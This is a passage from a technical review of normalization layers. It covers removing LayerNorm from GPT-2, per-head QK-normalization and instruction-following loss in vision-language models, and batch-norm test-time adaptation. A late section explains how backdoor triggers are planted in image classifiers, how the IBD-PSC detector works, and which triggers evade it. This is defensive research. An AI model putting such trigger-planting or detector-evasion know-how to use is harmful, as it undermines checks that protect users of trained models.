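| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Edited | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

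A perfectly calibrated model's average entropy equals its loss, so the difference between the two is a rough measure of overconfidence. By this measure, fine-tuning caused most of the increase in GPT-2 XL's overconfidence, and the edit added very little. Calibration error rose only in the edited model, but by just 0.003. Baroni and colleagues say that all their edited models are significantly overconfident, which is too strong a claim for GPT-2 XL.

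The entropy neurons described earlier, which moderate a model's confidence, offer one explanation for the change in GPT-2 Medium. The three strongest kept their large weights after the edit, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the loss. This confirms that they work through LayerNorm. They can't account for the whole effect, though, because disabling all three in the original model lowered entropy by just over 3 percent, while the edit lowered it by more than 11 percent.

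Kanavalau and colleagues describe another possible cause, which they call logit chasing. A final LayerNorm prevents the length of the last vector from affecting the logits. Without it, a longer vector produces larger logits, which lower the loss whenever the model's top choice is right. For example, suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first token is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second is correct. Training therefore encourages larger logits on text that the model already predicts well, and those larger logits increase the loss from its mistakes elsewhere.

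In small models trained on children's stories, removing the final normalization made the logits grow rapidly. A penalty that held the last vector to a fixed target length largely stopped this. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues doesn't prevent this growth, because it only makes tokens equal in scale, so they can all still grow together.

Logit chasing could thus have contributed to the overconfidence in GPT-2 Medium. The much smaller effect in GPT-2 XL fits this explanation, since its learning rate was a sixth of the medium model's and its weights could drift less. But Kanavalau and colleagues measured the size of the logits, not calibration, so the link remains a conjecture.

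### First tokens and attention sinks

The edit also changed how GPT-2 Medium processes the first token of a text. In the original model and the control, the length of that token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the edited model, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Baroni and colleagues saw the same flattening in runs without the auxiliary loss, so the constant divisor seems enough to cause it.

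Attention sinks were more durable. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 percent in the original model to 45.3 percent in the one without LayerNorm. If the sinks had depended entirely on the unusual length of the first token's vector, most of them should have disappeared.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model they trained without normalization. Its massive activations shrank. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Heads can apparently learn to put spare attention on the first token without a massive activation there.

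### Does LayerNorm matter once training is over?

Baroni and colleagues found evidence that a retrained GPT-2 can predict familiar kinds of text nearly as well without LayerNorm. Their conclusion from the small losses, that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", is broader than this evidence supports.

The original models' weights depend on LayerNorm. Heimersheim notes that GPT-2 "absolutely does not work" with fixed divisors until fine-tuning has adapted it. The XL model's failure, even after fine-tuning, shows that LayerNorm had been protecting it against extreme activations. These experiments mostly measured average loss, which this protection hardly affects on familiar text because extreme activations are rare there. The experiments also couldn't show whether removing LayerNorm changes how a model follows instructions or refuses harmful requests, because GPT-2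 is a base model.

Models trained without normalization from the start give further evidence about what it does. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer. The design came from plotting what LayerNorm does to activations in three trained networks for images and speech. About 99 percent of the values lay on a nearly straight line, and LayerNorm squashed the extreme ones. Dividing by a constant reproduces the straight part but not the squashing.

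After training on 200 billion tokens, Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that used Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm had losses that were equal or 0.01 higher, and their average scores on 15 benchmarks were the same. Image models needed the squashing that $\tanh$ provides. When Zhu and colleagues replaced $\tanh$ with a plain multiplication, two image models reached about 60 percent accuracy and then failed to train further.

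*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. An image model with an unbounded linear function in place of normalization failed to train. With the same function clipped at a maximum value, the model reached 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.3 percent with LayerNorm. Some slowly growing unbounded functions also worked, so the output doesn't need a strict limit, but for large inputs it must grow much more slowly than the input.

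This fits the GPT-2 results. A network seems to need something that limits extreme values during training. Once trained, it can adapt to a constant divisor, but then nothing limits the extreme values an input may produce. Dynamic Tanh before the output bounds the model's logits, so it should prevent losses in the hundreds of thousands, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

Unlike LayerNorm, Dynamic Tanh treats each entry separately, so a huge value in one channel doesn't shrink the others. With $\alpha=0.2$, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.10 whether or not the same vector contains a 2,500. Entropy neurons rely on LayerNorm's shrinking effect to moderate the model's confidence, so a model with Dynamic Tanh would probably have to learn another way to do this. Loss and benchmark accuracy don't show how well the replacement works.

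Dynamic Tanh is not always a safe replacement for LayerNorm. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained small models on limited data. With 64 million parameters and 1 million training tokens, Dynamic Tanh lowered the validation loss by 27 percent because it kept the model from memorizing its training text. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 19 percent. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to train, and Verma traced this to SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward layer that multiplies two signals and can push Dynamic Tanh into its flat region.

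Zhu and colleagues' Llama models trained without such trouble. They had tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for each model size, which they found mattered much more for language models than for other models. Verma's runs were also short, with fewer than two tokens per parameter compared with the usual recommendation of about 20. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the penalty in Verma's larger-data runs, which suggests that tuning explains at least part of the disagreement.

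### Attempts beyond the original GPT-2

Follow-up work in 2026 has varied the architecture more than the model size. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model that is the size of GPT-2 Small but has a different attention function and different feed-forward layers. The aim was to make parts of the model simple enough for mathematical proofs about their behaviour. Over 1.3 billion tokens of further training, the loss on web text rose by only 0.0087, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 57.2 to 52.5.

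This looks like the least damaging removal so far, but Somani compared the edited model with its starting point, not with a copy given the same extra training. In Baroni and colleagues' experiments, such a copy always improved, so the removal probably does more damage than this comparison shows. The result also comes from a single run, and Somani measured overall quality only by perplexity.

Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models that were closer to current designs, with RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU. They phased out the internal normalization during training and kept the final normalization layer. The loss ended 0.7 to 1.5 percent higher than with full normalization, and the largest model generated text up to 18 percent faster. But that model had only 30 million parameters, and they removed the normalization while the weights were still changing, which is easier than removing it from a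 finished model.

A trained Llama model is likely to be harder to work with. Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero in many trained models. This barely changed perplexity in GPT-2, but in Llama 3.2 1B it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9 to more than 6,000. GPT-2 may therefore have been an unusually easy case, since it could lose the massive activations on its first token without much harm.

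The mismatch would also be larger. Going by the earlier Llama 2 example, a constant that suited ordinary tokens would leave the first token about ninety times too large, compared with about ten times in GPT-2 Medium. A separate constant for such tokens, like the one Heimersheim used at first, might work as a starting point, because replacing Llama's massive activations with their averages leaves perplexity almost unchanged. Removing that separate constant afterwards would be harder.

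## How can normalization scales affect instruction following?

Levelling about a thousand normalization scales in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 44 points. The LayerNorm experiments on the older GPT-2 involved larger edits but couldn't test instruction following.

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) made this edit while studying why language models lose some text skills when they learn to handle images. They argue that the scales matter because the scales sustain attention sinks, the early tokens that absorb spare attention. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the scales matter.

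### Levelling the largest scales

The IFEval test has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as using no commas or repeating an exact phrase. The score is the share of prompts for which the model follows every rule.

In each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, three sets of scales affect the attention logits. One set, $\gamma_{\text{in}}$, belongs to the RMSNorm before attention. The other two belong to QK-normalization, which in this model treats each head separately:

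$$\hat q = \gamma_q\odot\frac{q}{\text{RMS}(q)}, \qquad \hat k = \gamma_k\odot\frac{k}{\text{RMS}(k)}$$

The heads in a layer usually all share the same $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ (*QK-Normed MLA*, 2026), so changing one entry in either alters the same channel in every head.

Choi and colleagues took the ten largest entries of each set in each layer and replaced them with that layer's average. Over 36 layers, this changes 1,080 numbers in a model with about 8 billion parameters. Editing all three sets together lowered the model's IFEval score by 44.4 points, from about 78 percent of prompts passed to about a third. When they edited one set at a time, the three losses added up to only 20.0 points.

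Testing each edit separately and adding up the losses would have missed more than half of the damage. Choi and colleagues suggest that two of the three sets can partly compensate for a change to the third. But softmax can produce the same pattern without any compensation. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and one leads by 6 in attention logits. That token gets 99.8 percent of the attention. If each edit lowers the lead by 2, any one edit leaves the token with 98.2 percent, but all three together leave it with 50 percent. Either way, edits that look harmless alone can do serious harm together, so they also need to be tested in combination.

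The experiment doesn't show that the edit harmed instruction following in particular. Choi and colleagues report no knowledge scores for the edited model and no measurement of its sinks, so the model may have become worse at everything. The scales $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ also affect the values that attention fetches, so some of the damage may be unrelated to where the heads attend. The experiment also lacks a comparison with levelling ten ordinary channels per layer.

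An older experiment on a different kind of transformer includes that comparison. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it for several language tasks, then set the LayerNorm scale and bias of one or two channels to zero in all 12 layers. These are some of the changes in score:

| Task | Channel 308 | Channel 381 | Both | Two random channels |
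|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 |
| Logical inference (MNLI) | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Zeroing both channels together lowered scores by more than the sum of the separate losses in seven of nine tests, with MRPC among the exceptions. Zeroing random channels had little effect, so the damage came from these particular channels. Zeroing both channels before fine-tuning instead lowered scores by at most 2.9 points on any test, which suggests that the other weights can adapt to the change.

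A scale's size is an imperfect guide to its importance. Zeroing BERT's 24 largest scales and their biases raised its loss from 2.30 to 2.74, while zeroing the 24 scales and biases of channels 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53. Choi and colleagues chose scales by size, so they may have missed some that matter more.

Very small scales can matter too. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that channels with unusually large activations tend to have tiny RMSNorm scales, such as 0.006 when the average is 1. Raising such a scale to the average would multiply that channel's contribution by about 170. Levelling every scale could therefore be far more harmful than levelling only the largest.

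Scales can also store much of what a model learns. *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention* (2023) adapted a language model to images by tuning its LayerNorms instead of all its weights. Compared with full fine-tuning, this made the model 12 percent better at captioning and 5 percent worse on a broader image benchmark.

### Sink Strength and the loss of text skills

Engineers usually build a model that reads images by attaching an image encoder to a trained language model and training the two together. Choi and colleagues extracted the language models from six such systems and compared each with a text-only model from the same family. Scores on MMLU and BoolQ, which test knowledge and comprehension, often rose and never fell by more than 2.3 points, but scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell in all six.

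They looked for a property of the text-only model that would predict this loss before any image training. Their measure, Sink Strength, starts from the share of attention $a$ that a head gives to its most attended token:

$$S = \text{median of } \log\frac{a}{1-a}, \qquad \text{attention share} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

At $S=0$, the most attended token gets half of a typical head's attention. This is the median over heads, token positions and roughly the last ten layers, using 15 short prompts.

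| Image model | QK-normalization | Sink Strength | Attention share | Net IFEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Each head separately | 2.36 | 91.4% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Each head separately | 2.36 | 91.4% | −5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 1.44 | 80.8% | −7.9 |
| InternVL3 | None | 1.18 | 76.5% | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 1.18 | 76.5% | −9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | Whole layer at once | 0.24 | 56.0% | −18.7 |

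Across six pairs, the rankings by Sink Strength and by loss have a correlation of 0.97. But image models built from the same text model necessarily have the same Sink Strength, so there are only four distinct values. In a larger set of 17 pairs, with 12 distinct values, the correlation was 0.88. Thirteen of those pairs came from the Qwen family.

In the larger set, the change in score also depends heavily on the image training. Ovis2-8B uses the same text model as InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, yet it lost 17.9 points, about twice as much as either. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gained 1.7 points although its Sink Strength was only 1.66. Sink Strength may help engineers identify risky text models, but they can't use it to predict how many points a model will lose in a given training run.

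Sink Strength measures how concentrated attention is, whether or not the most attended token is a sink. A head that attends sharply to the previous token also raises the score. In most models, though, the concentration of attention overlaps heavily with the strength of the sink.

### Why might normalizing each head protect a sink?

Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how much attention a sink can lose. Let $G$ be the log-odds of the sink before image training, the quantity whose median is Sink Strength. Let $B$ be the largest change that training makes to the gap in logits between the sink and any other token. Another token's weight relative to the sink can then grow by a factor of at most $e^B$, so the attention going to all the other tokens together is at most

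$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,G-B}}$$

With $G=2.36$ and $B=1$, the other tokens can get at most 20 percent of the attention, compared with 9 percent before the change. With $G=0.24$ and the same $B$, they can get up to 68 percent.

How large $B$ can get depends on the normalization. Write $\xi$ for the vector that enters attention, and suppose training changes the query matrix $W_q$ by $\Delta W$. The query then shifts by $\Delta W\xi$, so doubling the input doubles the shift. The same holds for keys. Without QK-normalization, the researchers obtain

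$$B \le \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\|\xi_q\|\,\big(\|W_q\|+\|W_k\|\big)\max_p\big(\|\xi_{\text{sink}}\|+\|\xi_p\|\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the matrices move, $c$ is a constant, and $p$ runs over the other tokens. QK-normalization divides the query by its own root mean square, which also doubles when the input doubles. The two effects cancel, and the limit becomes

$$B \le c\,\varepsilon\,\max|\gamma_q|\,\max|\gamma_k|\left(\frac{1}{m_q}+\frac{1}{m_k}\right)$$

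where $m_q$ and $m_k$ are the smallest ratios of a query's or key's root mean square to the length of its input. Both results hold only for small changes to the matrices, in one layer, with its inputs and scales held fixed.

The second formula allows more disturbance when the scales are larger, yet levelling the largest scales did harm. Both can be true because large scales can also create the sink's lead.

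Choi and colleagues' explanation of why training disturbs the sink most is less secure. They say the sink's massive activations make its input large, but $\xi$ has already been through RMSNorm, which gives every token's vector the same length before $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ multiplies it. The sink's input is longer than the others only if $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ is larger in the channels with massive activations. If those channels have tiny scales, like the ones Qiu and colleagues found, the sink's input would be shorter.

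Some models normalize all the heads in a layer together, with one shared divisor. This also cancels the size of the input, but a head with unusually small queries and keys keeps them small. If both are half the typical size, the head's attention logits are a quarter of what separate normalization would give, unless the learned scales compensate. Choi and colleagues think this explains the weak sinks in Olmo 3, the text model behind Molmo2-O. MolmoE-1B also uses shared normalization but fits this explanation less well, because its Sink Strength of 1.34 is higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL's text model, which has no QK-normalization.

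The researchers also estimated $B$ by comparing attention before and after image training. It was 2.1 and 2.5 in the two models that normalize each head separately, and between 2.5 and 5.0 in the three without QK-normalization. This agrees with the theory, but the estimates also include the effects of every other change that training made to the models. $G - B$ predicted the IFEval losses slightly less well than $G$ alone (correlations of 0.89 and 0.97).

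### Adding QK-normalization to a finished model

Even if QK-normalization can protect a model, adding it just before image training can weaken instruction following. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scores 59.9 on IFEval. They inserted QK-normalization in every head with all scales set to 1, then trained the model on images in two stages. The modified model scored 11 at the first checkpoint they tested and stayed behind an otherwise identical model without the insertion throughout training.

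Inserting the normalization changes the model before any training. With a head size of 128, every query and key now has a length of $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. If a head's queries and keys were both twice that long, its logits shrink to a quarter of their previous size. The normalization also removes any information carried by the length of a particular key.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, found that ordinary models do use this information. In a 190-million-parameter model trained without QK-normalization, they swapped the lengths of keys between texts and left their directions unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.188, equivalent to a 21 percent rise in perplexity. Swapping lengths separately within each head raised it by 0.769, which more than doubles perplexity. Swapping lengths and making them all equal both remove the link between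 a token and the length of its key, though they disturb the model in different ways.

The training after the insertion was also a poor way to repair the model. The first stage adjusted only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, so the language model couldn't adapt. The second stage trained the language model on 665,000 image-based examples. Gelberg and colleagues successfully added QK-normalization to SmolLM while removing RoPE, but they recalibrated the model on at least 30 billion tokens of text. Late insertion may therefore work with enough recalibration, or with starting scales that keep the logits near their original size, but Choi and colleagues tested neither.

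They also could not repair the damage after image training. They tried seven ways of merging the image-trained weights with the original ones in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. None restored Qwen2.5-VL's lost IFEval score, and only the two mildest mixtures avoided substantial further losses.

### A random change of equal size

Image training changes billions of weights, so the loss of instruction following might simply result from the size of that change. To test this, Choi and colleagues added random noise to every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving the normalization scales unchanged. They matched the size of the noise in each matrix to the difference between that matrix and its counterpart in Qwen2.5-VL.

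The noise lowered the IFEval score by 61.4 points, from 72.1 to 10.7. The real update had lowered it by 9.6, so random changes of equal size did about six times as much damage. The direction of a change therefore matters. Unlike random noise, training moves the weights in directions that keep the model useful for its training data.

In Anand's experiment with repeated fact edits, by contrast, random changes of equal size were almost harmless. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that random changes up to a certain size barely affect large models' performance, but larger ones make it collapse. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 facts probably stayed within that limit, while a full course of image training went past it. A random control therefore tests whether size alone explains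 an effect, but it doesn't provide a fixed standard for how much harm is normal.

### Do weaker sinks cause the loss?

The most direct evidence against this comes from Choi and colleagues' own comparison of image and text training. Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model, they trained one copy on images and another on general text instructions, with the same learning rate and number of steps:

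| Training step | Image training: Sink Strength | IFEval | Text training: Sink Strength | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.41 | 59.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 36.8 | 0.65 | 53.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 39.7 | 0.58 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 43.6 | 0.58 | 55.8 |

The image-trained copy ended with weaker sinks and a lower IFEval score, as the theory predicts. But its score fell 23 points in the first 1,000 steps, while its Sink Strength was higher than at the start, and then partly recovered as Sink Strength fell. Weakening sinks therefore can't have caused the early loss, unless the early damage was in heads that the median doesn't reflect.

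The released models raise a similar doubt. After image training, InternVL3 gave the first token 0.005 percent of its attention and LLaVA-OneVision gave it 50 percent, yet their IFEval losses differed by one point. InternVL3's attention sink may have moved to another token, however. Each model also gave the first token nearly the same attention on prompts it passed as on prompts it failed.

The training data offer a simpler explanation. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on examples with or without instructions about the format of the answer. They made an image version and a text-only version of each set. When a prompt allowed only the answers "positive" or "negative", a model trained without format instructions might reply "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". This happened with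 text-only training too. Adding 5,000 examples with format instructions (about 3 percent of the total) to a standard image dataset substantially reduced the problem.

A quick change in answering style would fit the sharp early drop in the 3-billion-parameter model. It would also explain why the copy trained on text instructions lost less, since the two copies' training data differed in content as well as in the use of images. But format instructions are unlikely to explain every lost text skill. In *LinguDistill* (2026), image training lowered a 460-million-parameter model's score on the HellaSwag reasoning test from 40.5 to 32.6 percent, and restricting the training to language-heavy sources raised it only to 32.9 percent.

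The apparent benefit of QK-normalization is also hard to separate from the effects of other design choices. *The novelty exposed* (2026) notes that Qwen3 added it but also dropped the bias terms that Qwen2 used in its queries, keys and values. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate QK-normalization as the cause.

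Tao and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of QK-normalization, because they trained models with and without it on the same data in the same order. At 7 billion parameters, the model without QK-normalization gave the first token 22.5 percent of its attention in 32-token texts and 3.9 percent in 512-token texts. With QK-normalization, the figures were 21.1 and 4.2 percent. Validation loss was also almost the same, at 2.89 without it and 2.90 with it.

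QK-normalization therefore didn't produce much stronger sinks in these models. But Tao and colleagues normalized all the heads in a layer together, as Olmo 3 does, so their result doesn't contradict the claim that normalizing each head separately protects a model. Their result does make shared normalization less likely to be the sole cause of Olmo 3's weak sinks, although averaging over heads could hide differences between them. Tao and colleagues didn't train their models on images or test instruction following.

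Choi and colleagues propose switching off QK-normalization in Qwen3 during image training to see whether its IFEval score collapses. That test would have the same flaw as the late insertion: Qwen3's weights have adapted to QK-normalization, so removing it could by itself break the model. It would be better to train matched models from scratch with and without per-head normalization, teach both to follow instructions, and then train both on the same images.

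## What have image networks shown about editing batch normalization?

Recomputing averages stored in an image classifier's normalization layers often improves its accuracy on noisy or blurred pictures. This edit needs no labels and changes no weights, but its effect depends on which pictures are processed together. One popular version, which also tunes the normalization scales, reduced a network's accuracy to chance when the network processed pictures one at a time.

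### Averages stored from training

Many image networks use batch normalization. A channel in such a network is a grid of numbers showing where in the picture some feature appears, and the layer treats each channel $c$ separately:

$$\text{BatchNorm}(x_c) = \gamma_c\,\frac{x_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Batch normalization computes its mean and standard deviation across many pictures, whereas LayerNorm works on one token at a time. During training, batch normalization uses the pictures in the current batch and keeps running averages of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$. At test time, it uses those stored averages, so the result for one picture doesn't depend on the others.

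The stored mean and variance come from the training pictures. If fog weakens a channel's response, subtracting the old mean no longer centres the values, and later layers receive numbers outside their usual range. An engineer can fix this by replacing $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ with the mean and variance computed from the foggy pictures.

### The gain on corrupted pictures

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this edit on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to 50,000 photographs. The usual score, mCE, expresses a network's errors as a percentage of those made by an older network, AlexNet, so lower is better. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard classifier:

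| Averages used | mCE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored from training | 76.7 | 39.2% |
| Training averages blended with those of 8 test pictures | 65.0 | 48.6% |
| All 50,000 test pictures with the same corruption | 62.2 | 50.7% |

The blend for $n$ test pictures is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The number $N$ sets how many test pictures the training average counts for. With a suitable $N$, even one test picture lowered the mCE to 71.4. Without the training averages, the edit needed about eight pictures to beat the unedited network.

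Schneider and colleagues tried the edit on 25 standard ImageNet networks, and all of them improved, typically by about 10 points. But the gain disappeared in networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, apparently because such broad training data left little for the edit to correct. One network's error score went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger network's rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

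In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) recompute the averages for each batch, then adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more confident. The method needs no labels because confident predictions tend to be right more often. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error rate of 44.0 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for recomputing the averages alone.

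A network's confidence is a poor guide when most of its predictions are wrong. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 percent.

### How a batch of one class erases the class

Suppose a channel helps a network distinguish cats from dogs. It gives three cats the values 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and three dogs −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If training had equal numbers of each, the stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is about 2.04. Now suppose that a test batch contains only the three cats, or only the three dogs, and the network normalizes it in one of three ways (leaving out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$):

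| Averages used | Three cats | Three dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored from training | 0.73, 0.98, 1.22 | −1.22, −0.98, −0.73 |
| The batch's own | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Equal blend of the two | 0.34, 0.68, 1.02 | −1.02, −0.68, −0.34 |

Normalizing with the stored training averages gives this channel positive values for cats and negative values for dogs. The cats' own mean is 4, so subtracting that instead removes what the cats have in common. Subtracting the dogs' own mean does the same for dogs, and later layers then receive identical numbers from this channel for either animal. Blending in the training averages keeps the classes apart, though less widely.

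A real network has many channels, and each average also covers many locations in a picture, so the loss would rarely be this complete.

### When adaptation fails

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines three problems: unbalanced classes, mixtures of corruptions, and small batches. Mixtures are a problem because one set of averages can't suit both fog and noise, and small batches give unreliable estimates.

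They applied Tent to three networks at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. One used batch normalization. The others used group normalization, which averages over groups of channels within one picture, and LayerNorm. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Normalization | Unedited | Tent, pictures sorted by class | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed | Tent, one picture at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
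| Group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| LayerNorm | 29.9 | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that gave every picture the same label would score 0.1 percent. The mixture was much less harmful at a lower severity, where Tent raised the batch-normalized network's accuracy from 39.7 to 41.1 percent.

Biased averages can't be the whole explanation, because the other two networks store no averages and still lost accuracy in some conditions. Those losses must come from tuning $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Niu and colleagues found that the group-normalized network came to assign nearly every picture to one class as it adapted to severe noise. Tent's objective allows this because a network that always gives the same answer with complete confidence has zero entropy.

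To fix this, they ignored pictures with uncertain predictions, made the tuning less sensitive to large updates, and restored the original scales if entropy fell too low. When the pictures were sorted by class, these changes raised accuracy to 37.2 percent with group normalization and 58.0 percent with LayerNorm.

### Where this stands in 2026

Replacing the averages is still a standard method. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that updating them worked better overall than keeping the training averages, even over long streams of pictures. But *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers commonly use batches of 200 pictures on smaller benchmarks, and calls such reliance on batch size unrealistic. In *Adapt in the Wild*, an extended version of their earlier work, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still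 name batch normalization as a key obstacle to stable adaptation.

The edit can also do harm under favourable conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, used batches of 200 pictures that all had the same corruption. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, replacing the averages alone raised accuracy by a mean of 12.2 points, with gains of 3.5 points at the lowest severity and 23 at the highest. But each of the three methods they tested, including Tent, lowered accuracy in six or seven combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The unedited network was already at least 90 percent accurate in those cases, so the edit had little to correct, and 200 pictures give a rougher estimate of the averages than a whole training set.

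Adapting to new pictures can also lower accuracy on familiar ones. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) trained networks on one kind of picture after another. Before each new round of training, they let the network adapt to unlabelled pictures of the next kind. In networks with batch normalization, this raised accuracy on the new kind from 30.4 to 56.4 percent, but lowered it by 27.5 points on the kind the network had just learned.

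Most of that loss came from sharing one set of averages. When the researchers sorted the test pictures by kind and normalized each kind with its own averages, the loss was 0.6 points. That figure comes from two adaptation methods, while the larger loss is a median over many more, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Users can't normally sort pictures this way, so Li Combeau and colleagues built a detector that uses simple statistics to estimate the probability that a picture is of the new kind. The network then applies the adaptation in proportion to that probability. This kept accuracy on the new kind at 55.1 percent and cut the accuracy loss on the previous kind to 0.5 points. The network can therefore avoid much of the damage from this edit by keeping its old averages and using the new ones only for pictures that are likely to be of the new kind.

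### Enlarging the scales to find planted triggers

An edit that damages a network can also reveal something about it. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training pictures and labels them all with a target class. The trained network assigns pictures with the trigger to that class and behaves normally on other pictures.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, detect such pictures as follows:

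1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last batch-normalization layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60 percent of a small set of clean pictures.
2. Make five edited copies, starting with that number of enlarged layers and adding one more each time.
3. Give a suspicious picture to the original network and note its label.
4. Average the five copies' confidence in that label, and flag the picture if the average exceeds 0.9.

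The reasoning is that sufficiently large activations push any picture towards the target class. A clean picture therefore loses its original label, while a picture with the trigger keeps its label because the network already placed it in the target class. Hou and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions about how the activations are distributed.

They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random picture with a trigger scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The average over seven attacks ranged from 0.969 to 0.992 across three datasets.

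By the same reasoning, the method should wrongly flag clean pictures from the target class. It flagged 69 percent of them for the WaNet attack, which warps the picture slightly instead of adding a patch, compared with 8 percent of clean pictures from other classes. For the white-square attack, it flagged only 0.2 percent of clean target-class pictures, so the problem depends heavily on the trigger.

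Later tests confirmed that the method works well on common triggers but found serious gaps. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with IBD-PSC, tested triggers that work only on pictures from particular classes. Against one such attack, SSDT, the method's AUROC was 0.49, 0.53 and 0.34 on three datasets, no better than chance. This may be because such a network has to recognize both the trigger and the original class, so the trigger alone doesn't keep the prediction from changing when the activations grow.

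Unbalanced training data also weakens IBD-PSC. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the target class much larger than most others. When the size ratio rose from 2:1 to 100:1, the share of poisoned pictures detected fell from 95.3 to 85.4 percent for the white-square trigger. For the Trojan attack, it fell from 90.3 to 47.1 percent, while false alarms rose from 10.0 to 22.9 percent. Although both groups were proposing rival detectors, their tests show that a clean result from IBD-PSC is weak evidence that a picture is safe.

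### What carries over to language models

LayerNorm and RMSNorm store no averages that an engineer could update, and the other texts in a batch can't bias them. The versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm do store an average, which they use as a constant divisor, and it can be just as wrong for unfamiliar inputs as batch normalization's averages.

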